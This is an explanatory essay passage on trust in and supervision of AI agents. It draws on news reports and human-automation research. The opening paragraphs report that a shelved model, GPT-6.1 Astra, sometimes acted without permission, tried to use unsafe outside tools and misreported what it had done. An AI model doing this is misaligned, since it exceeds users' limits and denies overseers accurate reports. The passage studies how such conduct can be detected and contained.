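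In terms of performance, process and purpose, a record of finished tasks is evidence of performance, while respect for authority concerns process, or how the agent gets its results. An agent can improve in one while getting worse in the other. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits.

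An AI model that OpenAI shelved after internal safety tests sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had or hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying there is a "trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

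Digital Trends reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks, but that Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. For example, an agent should work around a missing file but stop when a password is refused.

These accounts come mainly from OpenAI and give no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI had paused training its most capable systems after security incidents, but by then had resumed it with the systems' internet access cut off.

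Users can't easily learn from experience whether an agent stays within its authority. If a user who would notice every violation sees none in 300 jobs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. If the user would notice only one violation in five, perhaps because the agent's reports leave the others out, the rate could be as high as 1 in 20. Users who no longer approve each action depend even more on those reports.

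An organisation can reduce how much it needs to trust an agent by limiting what the agent can do. For example, an agent without access to the live database can't change it. The organisation then has to trust the access controls instead, but it can test those directly.

### What carries over from cars and control rooms

Workload seems to affect the supervision of software agents too. Reviewers in a study by He and colleagues checked a smaller share of the work as the amount grew, as operators with several tasks do. People can also approve requests without paying attention, just as Tesla drivers learned to satisfy hands-on-wheel warnings with a nudge.

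Findings about reaction time mostly don't apply to supervising software agents. A driver may have two seconds to prevent a crash, while a developer can usually test code before release and undo a bad change. The developer loses this advantage when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends money to the wrong account.

People probably become worse at spotting an agent's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer, but this has not been tested. The experiments on rare hazards used short clips of traffic, whereas a reviewer reading code has more time and can run tests. An experiment could plant the same flaws in the work of a reliable and an unreliable agent and compare how many of the flaws reviewers find in each.

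It is also unclear how trust changes when the system does. Guo and Yang's model treats a system's ability as constant, but three new AI models came out in six months during He and colleagues' study. Users might carry their old trust over to each new model, or start again from its reputation. Neither Anthropic's usage figures nor the studies by METR and He and colleagues can show which, because none of them include repeated ratings from users of how much they trusted the agent.
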